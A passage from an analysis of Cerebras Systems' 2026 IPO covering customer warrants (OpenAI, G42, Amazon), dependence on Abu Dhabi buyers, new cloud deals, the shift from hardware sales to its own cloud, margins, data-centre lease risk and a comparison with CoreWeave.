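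Cerebras spreads the cost of the warrants over the customer's purchases and deducts it from revenue, so this contra-revenue rises as Cerebras delivers more. The deduction was $2.1 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $44.3 million in the second. In the third it was $36.4 million, according to 24/7 Wall St., and Cerebras reported revenue of $210.8 million. The warrants reduced that revenue by about 15%, from $247.2 million.

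OpenAI's warrant accounts for only part of these amounts. In the first quarter, it accounted for $0.8 million of the $2.1 million. In the second quarter, Cerebras subtracted $28.0 million from hardware sales and $16.2 million from cloud and other services. The hardware deduction probably comes mostly from G42's warrants, since OpenAI has mainly bought cloud capacity. That deduction eliminated nearly all the gross profit on hardware, leaving $1.0 million on sales of $54.1 million.

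The accounts also understate what the warrant could cost shareholders. Cerebras uses the December 2025 value of $82.02 a share, however much the shares are worth later. On that basis the whole warrant costs $2.7 billion, but at the IPO price OpenAI would receive shares worth $6.2 billion. The $3.5 billion difference will never appear as contra-revenue unless the companies change the terms in a way that requires a new valuation. Other shareholders still bear that cost, because they will own a smaller part of the company.

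Cerebras adds the warrant cost back when it calculates core revenue, which makes that figure a better guide to what customers are paying for computing. GAAP revenue deducts the cost of the warrants customers receive for buying, so it better shows what Cerebras earns from them.

### Is Cerebras paying for its own sales?

In *circular finance*, a company's own money comes back to it as sales. Usually a supplier invests in a customer or lends to it, and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products. Sales financed this way can make demand look stronger than it is. Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent lent heavily to their customers in the late 1990s and lost money when many of those customers failed. More recent concerns are about AI deals, such as the plan Nvidia announced in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, a major user of its chips.

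Cerebras's sales to OpenAI cannot simply be Cerebras's own cash coming back, because the customer financed the supplier. The loan and the fees both move cash from OpenAI to Cerebras. The deal looks circular because OpenAI is Cerebras's customer, its lender and a potential part-owner.

However, OpenAI could sell the shares that have vested under its warrant and use the proceeds to pay Cerebras. The 10 million shares that have probably vested were worth $1.9 billion at the IPO price, enough to pay about 9% of a $20 billion contract. The buyers would then be covering part of OpenAI's bill, and Cerebras's other shareholders would have borne the cost through dilution. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this.

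The contract also raised the value of the shares that OpenAI received for signing it. Cerebras's valuation nearly tripled between the last private round before the contract and the first one after it, probably mainly because investors were excited about the contract.

If OpenAI ran short of money and cut its spending, Cerebras would lose sales and its shares would probably fall. OpenAI's stake would then lose value just when OpenAI most needed cash. For IPO investors, this risk matters more than whether the deal is called circular.

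The main reply to the charge of circularity is that the warrant is a volume discount. A customer ordering as much as OpenAI can expect a lower price, and Cerebras was short of cash, so it made sense to give the discount in shares. If OpenAI takes all 2 gigawatts at about $26.7 million per megawatt, it will pay about $53 billion. The warrant would be worth about 5% of that at the December 2025 share value, or 12% at the IPO price.

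The discount is larger if OpenAI buys only the 750 megawatts it has committed to. If the delivery shares are spread evenly over the 2 gigawatts, OpenAI would receive about 18.8 million shares in total, worth about 8% of a $20 billion contract at the December value and 17% at the IPO price.

OpenAI does not have to buy any computing capacity to earn the first two parts of the warrant, which make up 30% of it. It earned the first by making the loan and probably earned the second because other investors bid up Cerebras's shares.

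The loan shares look particularly generous. In early 2026 Cerebras also raised about $1.0 billion by selling 11.4 million preferred shares. It gave OpenAI the right to 4.5 million shares, about 39% as many, for a loan of the same size, even though it must repay the loan. Cerebras presumably gave some of those shares as a reward for signing the contract, not as payment for the loan.

OpenAI has a similar warrant from AMD, for up to 160 million shares at one cent each. AMD announced it in October 2025 alongside an agreement for OpenAI to use 6 gigawatts of its chips. The first shares vest when OpenAI deploys the first gigawatt, and later ones also depend on AMD's share price reaching certain targets. AMD therefore tied the stake more closely to purchases than Cerebras did. Cerebras, a much smaller company that needed both the order and the money, gave OpenAI nearly a third of its warrant on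 easier terms.

Even so, the shares cannot be OpenAI's main reason for buying. All the delivery shares together are worth $4.3 billion at the IPO price, and to earn them OpenAI would have to take 2 gigawatts of capacity for about $53 billion, so it must want the computing itself. OpenAI is also using the capacity it has bought. Cerebras reported in August that it was running GPT-5.6 Sol at 750 tokens a second.

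The demand therefore looks real, though OpenAI pays less than the contract's size suggests. The warrant does not reduce the risk that OpenAI will be unable to pay.

### OpenAI's leaders and Cerebras

The two companies had ties well before the contract. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was an early personal investor in Cerebras. In 2017, when OpenAI was still a small non-profit laboratory, its founders discussed merging with Cerebras or buying it, according to emails in the court record of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, thought a purchase would probably go through Tesla, Musk's car company, but no merger or purchase took place.

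Altman's investment created a conflict of interest. Cerebras's share price rose about fivefold between the September 2025 private round and the IPO, in large part because of OpenAI's order, and any early investor who kept their shares benefited. The conflict does not show that OpenAI overpaid or chose the wrong supplier, but it is a good reason for directors with no stake in Cerebras to have made the decision.

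The 2017 talks are some evidence against the deal being circular. OpenAI wanted Cerebras's technology two years before the company had a working chip and long before it offered OpenAI a warrant.

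## Who else buys from Cerebras, and how much depends on them?

Most of Cerebras's revenue has come from Abu Dhabi. G42 supplied 85% of it in 2024, and G42 and the university MBZUAI together supplied 86% in 2025. Their combined share fell to 74% in the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI will probably overtake them by 2027. Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft have also signed agreements with Cerebras, but there is little public information about how much they will buy.

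### Two customers, one group

G42's share of Cerebras's revenue fell from 85% to 24% in a year, but MBZUAI went from a minor customer to the largest one over the same period. The drop in G42's share therefore doesn't show that Cerebras became less dependent on a single buyer.

| Customer | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter 2025 | First quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 85% | 24% | 64% | 11% |
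| MBZUAI | probably below 10% | 62% | 24% | 63% |
| OpenAI | none | none | none | 9% |
| All others | 5% to 15% | 14% | 12% | 17% |

The annual figures come from the prospectus and the quarterly ones from the first-quarter report, where Cerebras calls its largest buyers Customer A and Customer B. Customer A appears to be MBZUAI, because the two documents list the same share for each, 78% of the money customers owed Cerebras at the end of 2025. Customer B is related to Customer A, so it must be G42.

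G42's spending fell from about $247 million in 2024 to $122 million in 2025, but MBZUAI spent $316 million in 2025. Together they spent about $439 million that year, and all other customers spent about $71 million.

Cerebras reports in a footnote that G42 and MBZUAI are "related parties with respect to each other". Under the US accounting standard, two organisations are related if one can control the other or significantly influence its management, or if someone else has that power over both. The concern is that one of them might not be free to pursue its own interests. Cerebras doesn't explain why the two are related, but the most likely reason is common influence from Abu Dhabi's rulers. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, a brother of the president of the United Arab Emirates, chairs G42, and the emirate's government founded MBZUAI, which is named after the president. Investors should therefore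 treat the two as one customer, because a single decision in Abu Dhabi could stop both from ordering.

Cerebras reports sales by region according to the customer's billing address, which can hide this dependence. In the first quarter of 2025, Europe, the Middle East and Africa together accounted for only 25% of revenue, although G42 and MBZUAI accounted for 88%. That 25%, or $24.6 million, is close to what MBZUAI alone bought, so Cerebras was apparently billing G42 in the United States.

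### What Abu Dhabi bought

In the first half of 2024, G42 bought 97% of the hardware Cerebras sold, according to Sacra's *Cerebras Revenue Concentrated in G42*. Its purchases began with a series of supercomputers called Condor Galaxy, the first of which combined 64 of Cerebras's second-generation machines in Santa Clara, California. The two companies used the supercomputers for language models that large American developers had little reason to build, such as Jais for Arabic and Sherkala for Kazakh. Cerebras later worked on Jais 2 with a G42 subsidiary and an MBZUAI institute, and provided the computing to train and run the model.

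Cerebras also sells services to the owners of its machines. It operates clusters in customers' data centres, supports the software under contracts of one to five years, and helps customers build models. In the first quarter of 2026, the two Abu Dhabi customers spent about $143 million, but Cerebras's hardware sales to all customers were $110.6 million, so at least about $30 million of Abu Dhabi's spending must have gone on cloud capacity and other services.

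Cerebras held $368.4 million of customers' advance payments at the end of March 2026, slightly more than it held at the end of December. If all of that came from customers in Abu Dhabi, it would cover about two and a half quarters of their purchases at the first-quarter rate.

It is less clear what happened to the $1.43 billion of purchases G42 committed to in May 2024. Between July 2024 and March 2026, Cerebras's revenue from G42 was roughly $270 million, or about $710 million including MBZUAI. Unless the companies had changed the agreement, about half of the commitment had not yet become revenue, even if the university's orders count towards it.

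### Shares at a cent each

Cerebras gave G42 two warrants in the months before the IPO, both priced at one cent a share. G42 exercised the December 2025 warrant, for 1,857,516 shares, in full in January. It also exercised the April 2026 warrant, for 1,655,975 shares, in full by its expiry on 15 April, two days before the public filing. In total, G42 paid about $35,000 for shares worth $650 million at the IPO price.

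Both warrants were fully vested from the start, so G42, unlike OpenAI, did not have to meet any conditions to earn the shares.

Cerebras still accounts for the G42 warrants as a discount on sales, which will reduce its reported revenue by a total of $301.8 million, about two and a half times what G42 spent in 2025. As a volume discount alone, the warrants would make sense only if G42 went on to buy far more. Cerebras may also have been compensating G42 for the share purchase it lost when its 2024 agreement lapsed after the CFIUS review, but that is a guess.

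The warrants made G42 a shareholder again, with about 1.6% of Cerebras in June 2026. Its shares carry no votes.

### Selling to the Emirates

Cerebras still needed a licence to ship its systems to the Emirates. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion" rule, which would have limited how much advanced AI computing most countries, including the Emirates, could import. The Trump administration announced in May that it would scrap the rule, two days before companies had to comply with it. Later that week, the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi.

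The older licence requirement remained, so going into 2026 a sale to the Emirates still depended on whether the US government approved the buyer. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting conditions.

This easing makes the government less likely to block Cerebras's sales, but it also makes it easier for G42 to get Nvidia's best chips, so G42 has less reason to buy from a smaller supplier.

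How much the export licences matter depends on where the machines go. In 2024, all of G42's machines were in the United States or bound for it. Cerebras appears to bill MBZUAI abroad, but that does not show where the machines are. If MBZUAI's machines are in Abu Dhabi, Cerebras's largest customer depends on export licences in a way G42 did not. In the May 2026 prospectus, Cerebras warned that changes in the laws that apply to G42, MBZUAI or the Emirates could harm its business.

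### Amazon's lease and warrant

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, signed a term sheet, or outline of a deal, with Cerebras in March 2026. Term sheets are often not binding, but much of this one was, including the prices, an exclusivity clause, a minimum capacity and a first lease of several years. AWS was to install Cerebras machines in its own data centres, which no other cloud company of its size had done.

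In the prospectus, Cerebras refers to "our minimum capacity commitments to AWS", which suggests that Cerebras has to make the minimum capacity available, not that AWS has to take it. The first lease was AWS's only clear commitment to spend money. The two companies still had to negotiate a full contract, and Cerebras warned that they might fail to agree.

AWS and Cerebras signed a commercial agreement on 19 June, and Cerebras issued the warrant it had promised in March. The warrant lets Amazon buy up to 2,696,678 non-voting shares at $100 each until June 2033. A tenth of the shares, 269,668, vested immediately. The rest vest in stages if Amazon's payments to Cerebras reach certain totals within five years. According to the prospectus, Amazon would have to buy far more than the first lease to earn them, though some other events can also trigger vesting. For example, if another company takes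 over Cerebras, Amazon is guaranteed at least 60% of the warrant shares.

Amazon got much less generous terms than G42 or OpenAI. Its warrant lets it buy Cerebras shares at $100 each. The companies agreed on that price in March, and it was 12% above what private investors had paid a few weeks earlier, so Amazon would profit only if Cerebras became more valuable. At the IPO price, the whole warrant would be worth about $229 million after Amazon paid for the shares, compared with $6.2 billion for OpenAI's.

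Cerebras recorded $199 million in warrant value in the second quarter, not counting OpenAI's. G42's April warrant accounts for $149.4 million of that, at $90.23 a share, and the Amazon rights that vested in June probably account for the remaining $50 million or so.

The main product from Cerebras and AWS is a disaggregated inference service. In August, Cerebras said it expected to bring the service to Amazon Bedrock, where companies rent AI models, in the first quarter of 2027.

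### Oracle and Microsoft

Cerebras presented two more cloud agreements with its third-quarter results on 12 November 2026. Oracle will build Cerebras's inference technology into its cloud and start the service in 2027, according to *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026), a report in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报. Oracle had already named Cerebras in March among the chip designers whose products it offered, gmt8press reported, well before customers could use the service.

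The other agreement is with Microsoft. Feldman said the companies had signed it about a month earlier and that he expected revenue to start in the first quarter of 2027, Wheatley reported. He gave few other details and promised more in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft стала третьим клиентом-гиперскейлером Cerebras* (2026).

| Cloud company | What it has signed | What it plans | Expected start |
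|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Term sheet in March 2026, full agreement on 19 June | Cerebras machines in its own data centres and a service on Bedrock | Bedrock service in the first quarter of 2027 |
| Oracle | Agreement presented in November 2026 | Cerebras inference as part of Oracle's cloud | 2027 |
| Microsoft | Agreement from about October 2026 | Undisclosed | First revenue in the first quarter of 2027 |

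These agreements could matter more for the customers they reach than for their initial size, because a bank or retailer that already rents computing from Amazon or Microsoft can add Cerebras's service without taking on a new supplier. But few customers may choose it, and all three cloud companies also sell Nvidia's GPUs. AWS's exclusivity clause evidently did not stop Cerebras from signing with AWS's rivals, so the clause may cover only a particular product or period.

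Cerebras's remaining performance obligations give some idea of how large its orders are. They rose from $25.0 billion at the end of March to $25.4 billion in June. By November they were $26.1 billion, according to International Business Times' *Cerebras Stock Surges After Microsoft Deal* (2026). Wheatley wrote that the small increase did little to settle concerns that the cloud deals were small.

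That is a reasonable reading for Amazon, whose agreement dates from June. New orders must have exceeded the $1.1 billion increase, because Cerebras was also filling old ones, but they were still small beside OpenAI's. The criticism is weaker for Microsoft. Wheatley describes the $26 billion as the total at the end of the quarter, 30 September, so it excludes Microsoft's order if that was signed in October.

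### Smaller customers

Cerebras has many other cloud customers, but each is small. In the second quarter of 2026, it signed deals to supply cloud capacity to Cognition, which makes an AI software engineer called Devin, and Lovable, whose users build apps by describing them. Cerebras also named the payments company Block, the design software maker Figma, the research service AlphaSense and the drug company GSK as users of its fast inference. The security company CrowdStrike uses it to run language models that check business traffic as it crosses the network.

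Developers can also buy small amounts of Cerebras's computing through marketplaces such as OpenRouter and Hugging Face. Some customers pay only for the tokens they use and have no obligation to keep buying, though some who start that way later reserve capacity.

Customers other than OpenAI and the two in Abu Dhabi spent about $33 million in the first quarter of 2026, nearly three times the $12 million of a year earlier, while Cerebras's total revenue not quite doubled. But these customers alone would not support the company, which was spending $75 million a quarter on research and development. Cerebras also warns that many of its cloud customers are start-ups that need a lot of capital and may not survive.

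### From Abu Dhabi to OpenAI

Cerebras depended less on Abu Dhabi in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it still relied almost as heavily on a few buyers. Abu Dhabi's share of first-quarter revenue fell from 88% to 74%. With OpenAI included, the largest buyers' share fell only from 88% to 83%.

The change probably sped up after March. Hardware revenue, most of which had come from Abu Dhabi, fell from $110.6 million in the first quarter to $68.9 million in the third, while revenue from cloud and other services rose from $82.8 million to $141.9 million. If Abu Dhabi bought all the hardware in both quarters, its spending on services stayed the same, and OpenAI accounted for all the growth in cloud revenue, then Abu Dhabi supplied about 48% of third-quarter revenue, OpenAI 36% and everyone else 16%. OpenAI's true share is probably lower, since customers such as Cognition and Lovable must account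 for some of the growth.

OpenAI's share of future revenue is much larger. Its contract is worth more than $20 billion, or at least about 80% of the $25.0 billion that Cerebras had under contract in March. Feldman expects revenue to triple in 2027, which would bring it to about $2.9 billion. Contracts signed by the end of 2025, mainly OpenAI's, could supply most of that, even if the new cloud agreements brought in very little. If the Abu Dhabi customers kept buying at the rate of early 2026, they would supply only about 20% of 2027 revenue.

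Cerebras's dependence on a few customers is therefore mostly shifting from Abu Dhabi to OpenAI. Cerebras will be less exposed to export policy and one foreign government's plans, but more exposed to OpenAI's finances and to its own ability to deliver on time. Its sales will become less concentrated only if sales to cloud companies and smaller customers grow faster than sales to OpenAI. That is unlikely before 2029, because 750 megawatts of OpenAI's order are due by the end of 2028.

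## Why did Cerebras move from selling machines to running its own cloud?

Cerebras started renting out computing power because few companies would buy an unfamiliar, expensive machine, while many would pay for the fast answers it produces. Hardware still supplied 70.3% of revenue in 2025, and cloud and other services overtook it only in the second quarter of 2026. The cloud brings in steadier revenue, but Cerebras now has to pay for the machines and buildings itself, and earning that money back can take years.

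### Three ways to pay for a Cerebras machine

Some customers buy the machines outright, as G42 did, and put them in a data centre of their choice. Under US accounting rules, a seller counts revenue when the customer takes control of the goods, which for a computer is usually on delivery. If the customer also buys support, the seller counts that revenue gradually over the term of the contract.

Other customers reserve capacity on machines that Cerebras owns and runs. OpenAI reserves by far the most. Its fees are take-or-pay, meaning it owes them whether or not it uses the capacity, so Cerebras can record the revenue steadily as it makes the capacity available. Smaller customers can pay by the token instead, in which case Cerebras earns revenue only when they send requests.

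Reserved machines can still serve people who pay by the token. In August 2026, Cerebras announced that it was powering Ultrafast mode, a faster tier of the service that gives developers access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI has to pay for its reserved capacity even if few developers want the extra speed.

Selling a machine brings in money much sooner than renting it out. Suppose a machine costs $450,000 to build and earns $800,000 either way. If Cerebras sells it, the company books $800,000 of revenue and $350,000 of gross profit in one quarter. If Cerebras rents it out for four years, it books $50,000 of revenue a quarter and about $28,000 of depreciation, the cost of the machine spread over its working life. That leaves about $22,000 a quarter for rent, electricity, staff and profit. Recovering the $450,000 build cost would take more than two years of fees.

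A company that switches from selling machines to renting them out can report lower revenue for a while even if it is building more of them. Cerebras's total revenue fell from $193.4 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $180.1 million in the second, which was still 74% higher than a year earlier because the cloud had grown quickly.

### The balance turned in 2026

The table shows GAAP revenue in millions of dollars. The figures come from quarterly results published by Cerebras (2026) and 24/7 Wall St., and those for the second half of 2025 are partly calculated from the annual totals.

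| Quarter | Hardware | Cloud and other services | Services as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | 69.7 | 29.8 | 30% |
| April to June 2025 | 70.3 | 33.0 | 32% |
| July to September 2025 | 96.8 | 38.9 | 29% |
| October to December 2025 | 121.7 | 49.8 | 29% |
| January to March 2026 | 110.6 | 82.8 | 43% |
| April to June 2026 | 54.1 | 126.0 | 70% |
| July to September 2026 | 68.9 | 141.9 | 67% |

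Cloud and other services made up 27.0% of revenue in 2024 and 29.7% in 2025, so the mix had hardly changed by the time Cerebras filed for its IPO. Renting out machines accounted for an even smaller share, because the category also includes help with building models and support for machines that customers own.

Cerebras had started preparing for the change about a year earlier. In March 2025 it announced six new inference data centres in North America and Europe. It spent $98.2 million on property and equipment that quarter, more than four times what it spent in all of 2024.

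GAAP figures exaggerate the drop in hardware revenue in 2026, because much of the deduction for customers' warrants falls on hardware. In the second quarter, GAAP hardware revenue was 23% lower than a year earlier, but core hardware revenue, which adds the warrant cost back, was 17% higher. In the third quarter, core hardware revenue was $86.0 million, according to 第一财经's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026). It fell 11% from a year earlier, while GAAP hardware revenue fell 29%.

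The cloud supplies most of Cerebras's revenue by either measure. It accounted for 61% of core revenue in the second quarter and 63% in the third. *Cloud growth to power two-thirds of Cerebras revenue in 2026* (Kansal, 2026) reported in June that analysts expected the cloud to supply two-thirds of full-year revenue. Its share of GAAP revenue was 60% over the first nine months, so that forecast depends on a large fourth quarter for the cloud.

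### Why customers would rather rent

A company that buys a CS-3 needs plenty of power, chilled coolant and engineers willing to learn a new system. It also takes the risk that Cerebras won't be around to support the machine in five years. Cerebras' early customers were mostly laboratories and drug companies, which could justify that trouble for a special project, but an ordinary software company usually could not. A developer who rents can send a few requests to the service and stop if the results are poor.

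Renting also makes it easier for Cerebras to offer new models. By June 2026, Cerebras had begun letting business customers try Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with more than a trillion parameters, and Gemma 4, a much smaller Google model. Customers could test either model without buying a machine.

Programmers often have to wait for a coding assistant to finish, so demand for programming tools gave Cerebras a market where speed was worth paying for. OpenAI's Codex-Spark, which runs on Cerebras machines, produces more than 1,000 tokens a second. Cognition and Lovable, two of the cloud customers Cerebras signed in 2026, also sell programming tools.

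Cloud revenue is also steadier. Feldman said in August that hardware sales naturally go up and down, according to 华尔街见闻's *Cerebras大跌！硬件营收意外下滑* (2026). In Cerebras's accounts, hardware revenue fell by more than half between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, or by about a third without the warrant deduction. Revenue from cloud and other services grew in every quarter from the start of 2025.

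Cerebras was already spending heavily on data centres when it signed the OpenAI contract in December 2025, so the contract made the cloud business much bigger but was not the original reason for it. Revenue from cloud and other services then rose by $33.0 million in one quarter, and OpenAI accounted for only about half of that increase. OpenAI matters more to the future size of the business, because its 750-megawatt order is far larger than any other customer's.

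Feldman told 华尔街见闻 that Cerebras would keep both its hardware and cloud businesses. In November he described three routes to customers, as 证券时报 reported: selling machines, running its own cloud, and supplying other companies' clouds. Keeping both businesses seems sensible, because a government or a large bank may insist on keeping its data in its own building, and cash from selling machines helps pay for the ones Cerebras rents out.

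### What the cloud did to profit margins

In 2024, cloud and other services brought in $78.3 million and cost $30.2 million. In 2025 they brought in $151.6 million and cost $106.2 million, according to the tables in the prospectus. The gross margins were therefore:

*2024: (78.3 − 30.2) ÷ 78.3 = 61.4%*

*2025: (151.6 − 106.2) ÷ 151.6 = 29.9%*

Revenue nearly doubled, rising by $73.3 million, but costs rose by $76.0 million, so gross profit fell slightly. The hardware margin rose from 35.2% to 42.9% over the same period.

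Gross margin changed suddenly in the spring of 2025, but the annual figures don't show it. The table gives GAAP gross margins, with the last two quarters of 2025 combined.

| Period | Hardware | Cloud and other services |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | 30.5% | 68.2% |
| April to June 2025 | 33.6% | 25.6% |
| July to December 2025 | 49.8% | 18.7% |
| January to March 2026 | 41.3% | 48.9% |
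| April to June 2026 | 1.8% | 19.5% |

A cloud company has to pay for a data centre before customers fill it, and rent and staff cost about the same whether the machines are busy or idle. This probably explains much of the drop in 2025. The cost of cloud and other services rose by $15.1 million in the second quarter of 2025 from the previous quarter, but it is unclear exactly which costs jumped. Depreciation across the whole company rose by only about $1.5 million and non-cash lease expense barely changed, so electricity, staff, start-up costs and space rented on short terms are more likely causes.

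Margins recovered at the start of 2026, when customers began to fill the capacity. The cost of cloud and other services rose from about $36 million a quarter in the second half of 2025 to $42.3 million in the first quarter of 2026, while revenue from them nearly doubled, from an average of $44.3 million a quarter to $82.8 million. This is the best evidence so far that the cloud can become quite profitable when customers use enough of its capacity.

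In the second quarter, the cost of cloud and other services rose to $101.4 million, and the margin fell to 19.5%. This was partly because the IPO caused Cerebras to record a large expense for employees' shares. Warrants also reduced revenue. The core margin, which excludes the share expense and the effect of the warrants, fell less, from 53% to 42%.

Most of the remaining drop came from a shortage of machines and places to put them. To meet demand, Cerebras temporarily rented back some systems from cloud customers at a high price, according to a summary of the August earnings call on the trading platform Webull. Cerebras had probably sold them these machines earlier. According to the summary, the rentals lowered the company's core gross margin by about five percentage points, or roughly $10 million in the quarter. Without that cost, the core margin on the cloud would have been about 50%,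 close to its first-quarter level.

第一财经 reported an overall GAAP gross margin of 20% in the third quarter. 证券时报 wrote that the cloud margin had risen sharply, presumably from a year earlier, while the hardware margin was under pressure. These figures imply a cloud margin of about 30% if hardware only broke even, and less if hardware made any gross profit.

According to Webull, Cerebras told analysts that margins would improve in the fourth quarter as its own data centres opened, and it has a long-term target of more than 60%. That target looks hard to meet on the OpenAI contract. At $20 billion over four-year terms, OpenAI pays about $6.7 million a year for each megawatt. A megawatt needs 32 to 40 CS-3s, whose parts cost $14.4 million to $18.0 million at SemiAnalysis's estimate of $450,000 per machine. Spread over four years, the parts alone cost $3.6 million to $4.5 million of the yearly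 fee.

That would leave a gross margin of 33% to 46% even if OpenAI reimbursed every dollar spent on buildings and power. If the machines stayed in paid use for five years, the margin would be 46% to 57%. The contract may be worth somewhat more than $20 billion, and parts should get cheaper as Cerebras orders more of them. The CS-4 may also help by requiring fewer wafers per megawatt. But Cerebras probably needs at least one of these improvements to reach 60%.

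### Long leases and shorter customer contracts

Cerebras spent $382.7 million on property and equipment in 2025 and another $548.9 million in the first half of 2026, $416.9 million of it in the second quarter.

At SemiAnalysis's estimated parts cost, $548.9 million would buy machines for about 30 to 38 megawatts, while OpenAI's order reportedly calls for 250 megawatts in each of three years. Cerebras must have planned a far larger increase in spending, unless its machines cost much less than that estimate or OpenAI buys some of them outright.

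Cerebras rents its data centres. Its lease liabilities, which are the future rent it owes, adjusted to today's value, rose from $261.8 million at the end of 2025 to $568.8 million at the end of June 2026. The full commitment is larger, because a tenant adds a lease to its balance sheet only when the landlord hands over the space, so the total excludes any leases signed for buildings still under construction.

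In August, Cerebras said it had more than 600 megawatts of data-centre capacity running or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027. By November the figure was 700 megawatts, 24/7 Wall St. reported. If Cerebras delivers 250 megawatts a year to OpenAI, 500 of those 700 megawatts will go to OpenAI by the end of 2027. That would leave about 200 megawatts for other customers, provided every building opens on time.

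Some of the new capacity is in Europe. Cerebras announced a major expansion there in July, and a data centre in Mikkeli, in southern Finland, in September. A seven-year agreement for capacity supports the Finnish project. Cerebras probably has to pay for all seven years, in which case its commitment will last three or four years longer than the initial terms in OpenAI's contract.

The difference in length matters because Cerebras still owes rent after a customer leaves. Suppose it leases a building for seven years at $10 million a year, and a customer reserves all of it for four. If the customer leaves when its contract ends and nobody replaces it, Cerebras owes $30 million in rent for the remaining three years. The machines will also be four years old by then, so Cerebras may have to cut its price to attract a new customer.

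A young company that has never made an operating profit may stop paying rent, so landlords commonly ask such a tenant for a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the tenant doesn't. To get one, the tenant may have to set cash aside or use part of a credit line. A lease can therefore tie up Cerebras's money before it has installed any machines. Cerebras has a credit line of up to $850 million, which it says will help it acquire data centres faster.

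A shortage of data-centre space, more than a lack of demand, seems to have limited Cerebras's cloud in 2026. In June, management said that the cloud margin would fall for a time because Cerebras was renting capacity from other companies while it prepared its own (MarketBeat, 2026). *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites* (Dina, 2026) also attributes the pressure on margins to a lack of data-centre space. In the second quarter, Cerebras rented back machines at a high price, which it would have had no reason to do if it had spare capacity.

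Making enough machines could become the next limit. Cerebras said in August that it would increase its manufacturing capacity more than tenfold during 2026, with new production lines at three contract manufacturers, and that it had secured the wafers it needed from TSMC. Cerebras does not use the separate memory chips, advanced packaging or 3-nanometre manufacturing that other AI chipmakers were competing for. Its older manufacturing process is an advantage in this respect, but does not help with the shortage of buildings.

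### How similar is Cerebras to CoreWeave?

CoreWeave is the best-known company specialising in renting out AI computing. It began as a cryptocurrency miner, moved to renting out Nvidia GPUs, and listed on Nasdaq in March 2025. Like Cerebras, it puts its machines mostly in leased buildings and sells most of its capacity under take-or-pay contracts. According to its prospectus, such contracts supplied 96% of its 2024 revenue, and Microsoft alone supplied 62%. OpenAI is also a customer, with contracts worth up to $22.4 billion as of September 2025.

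The main difference is that CoreWeave buys its chips from Nvidia, while Cerebras designs its own. The price CoreWeave pays for a GPU includes a large profit for Nvidia. Cerebras pays what its machines cost to make, plus the cost of research, which came to $243.3 million in 2025. If Cerebras can spread the research cost over many more machines, it should be able to earn more from each one than CoreWeave does.

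CoreWeave's chips are easier to reuse than Cerebras's. Almost every AI company already has software that runs on Nvidia GPUs, so if one customer leaves, CoreWeave can offer the same machines to hundreds of others. Far fewer companies use Cerebras machines. This also matters to lenders, who could rent out or sell a borrower's GPUs if the borrower failed to pay.

CoreWeave used that advantage to borrow heavily. It had about $8 billion of debt at the end of 2024, and its interest expense of $361 million that year exceeded its operating profit of $324 million. Cerebras has relied mostly on selling shares. At the end of June 2026 it had $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments, including restricted cash, and its only large loan was the one from OpenAI. It can therefore survive a bad year more easily than a company that owes interest every quarter, but its existing shareholders own less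 of the company than they would if it had borrowed instead.

Cerebras's and CoreWeave's published gross margins are hard to compare because the companies account for depreciation differently. CoreWeave's 2024 accounts imply a gross margin of 74%, but they put most of the depreciation on its GPUs under a separate heading, "technology and infrastructure". Subtracting those expenses too, which include some engineering costs, leaves 24% of revenue. Cerebras's 30% gross margin for cloud and other services in 2025 therefore looks normal for a company that is building quickly. CoreWeave also spreads the cost of its servers over six years, while Cerebras uses three to five. For a $450,000 machine, annual depreciation is $75,000 over six years and $112,500 over four.

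In November 2025, CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast for the year because an outside developer had fallen behind on a data centre. The customer agreed to a later schedule, and CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract. OpenAI might well accept a similar delay from Cerebras, but it would not have to.

### Is Cerebras taking on a landlord's risks?

When a chipmaker sells its machines, the buyer bears the risk that buildings will sit empty, construction will run late or the equipment will no longer be useful in five years. Cerebras now carries those risks for most of its business. Investors who thought they were buying a rival to Nvidia could reasonably object that they own something closer to a property company. 华尔街见闻 similarly wrote in August that the rise of the cloud had cast doubt on Cerebras's image as a rival to Nvidia.

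Cerebras's main answer to the risk of empty data centers is that OpenAI, its largest customer, has already committed to pay. That commitment should protect Cerebras for the next few years, as long as it delivers on time and OpenAI can pay. It does little to address the risk after the first terms begin to end, in about 2029.

Some customers also pay part of the building costs directly. Cerebras calls this *pass-through* revenue because it spends nearly all of it on the paying customer's data-centre costs. In the second quarter of 2026, it received $14.5 million this way and spent $14.1 million. That spending was 14% of the total cost of cloud and other services, so Cerebras has to recover most of that cost through its ordinary prices.

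Cerebras is in a riskier position than a landlord, because it rents the data centers and owns only the computers inside. A building may still be valuable in 20 years, but computers lose their value much faster. Renting out computers can be a very good business while computing capacity is scarce. If supply catches up with demand before the leases run out, customers can move to providers with newer computers while Cerebras still owes rent.

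Cerebras can reduce this risk by letting other companies provide the buildings. Amazon is installing Cerebras machines in its own data centres, and Oracle plans to offer Cerebras inference through its cloud. Cerebras should need fewer new leases under these deals, but it will probably have to share the revenue and may still own some of the machines. Until the deals grow much larger, most of its cloud revenue will depend on buildings that Cerebras itself has to find and pay for.

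## Who controls Cerebras, and what risks did buyers accept?

Investors in the IPO got about 14% of Cerebras but less than 1% of the votes. Founders and earlier investors hold shares with 20 votes each, so together they can elect every director and decide whether to sell the company. IPO buyers paid $185 per share, with $29.51 of net tangible assets behind each one, and relied on accounts from a company that had disclosed serious weaknesses in its financial controls.

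### Twenty votes, one vote or none

Cerebras has three classes of shares, with the same right to dividends but different voting rights. The table shows the classes just after the IPO, using the share counts in the final prospectus.

| Class | Votes per share | Main holders | Shares | Part of all shares | Part of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | IPO buyers | 30.0 million | 13.7% | 0.8% |
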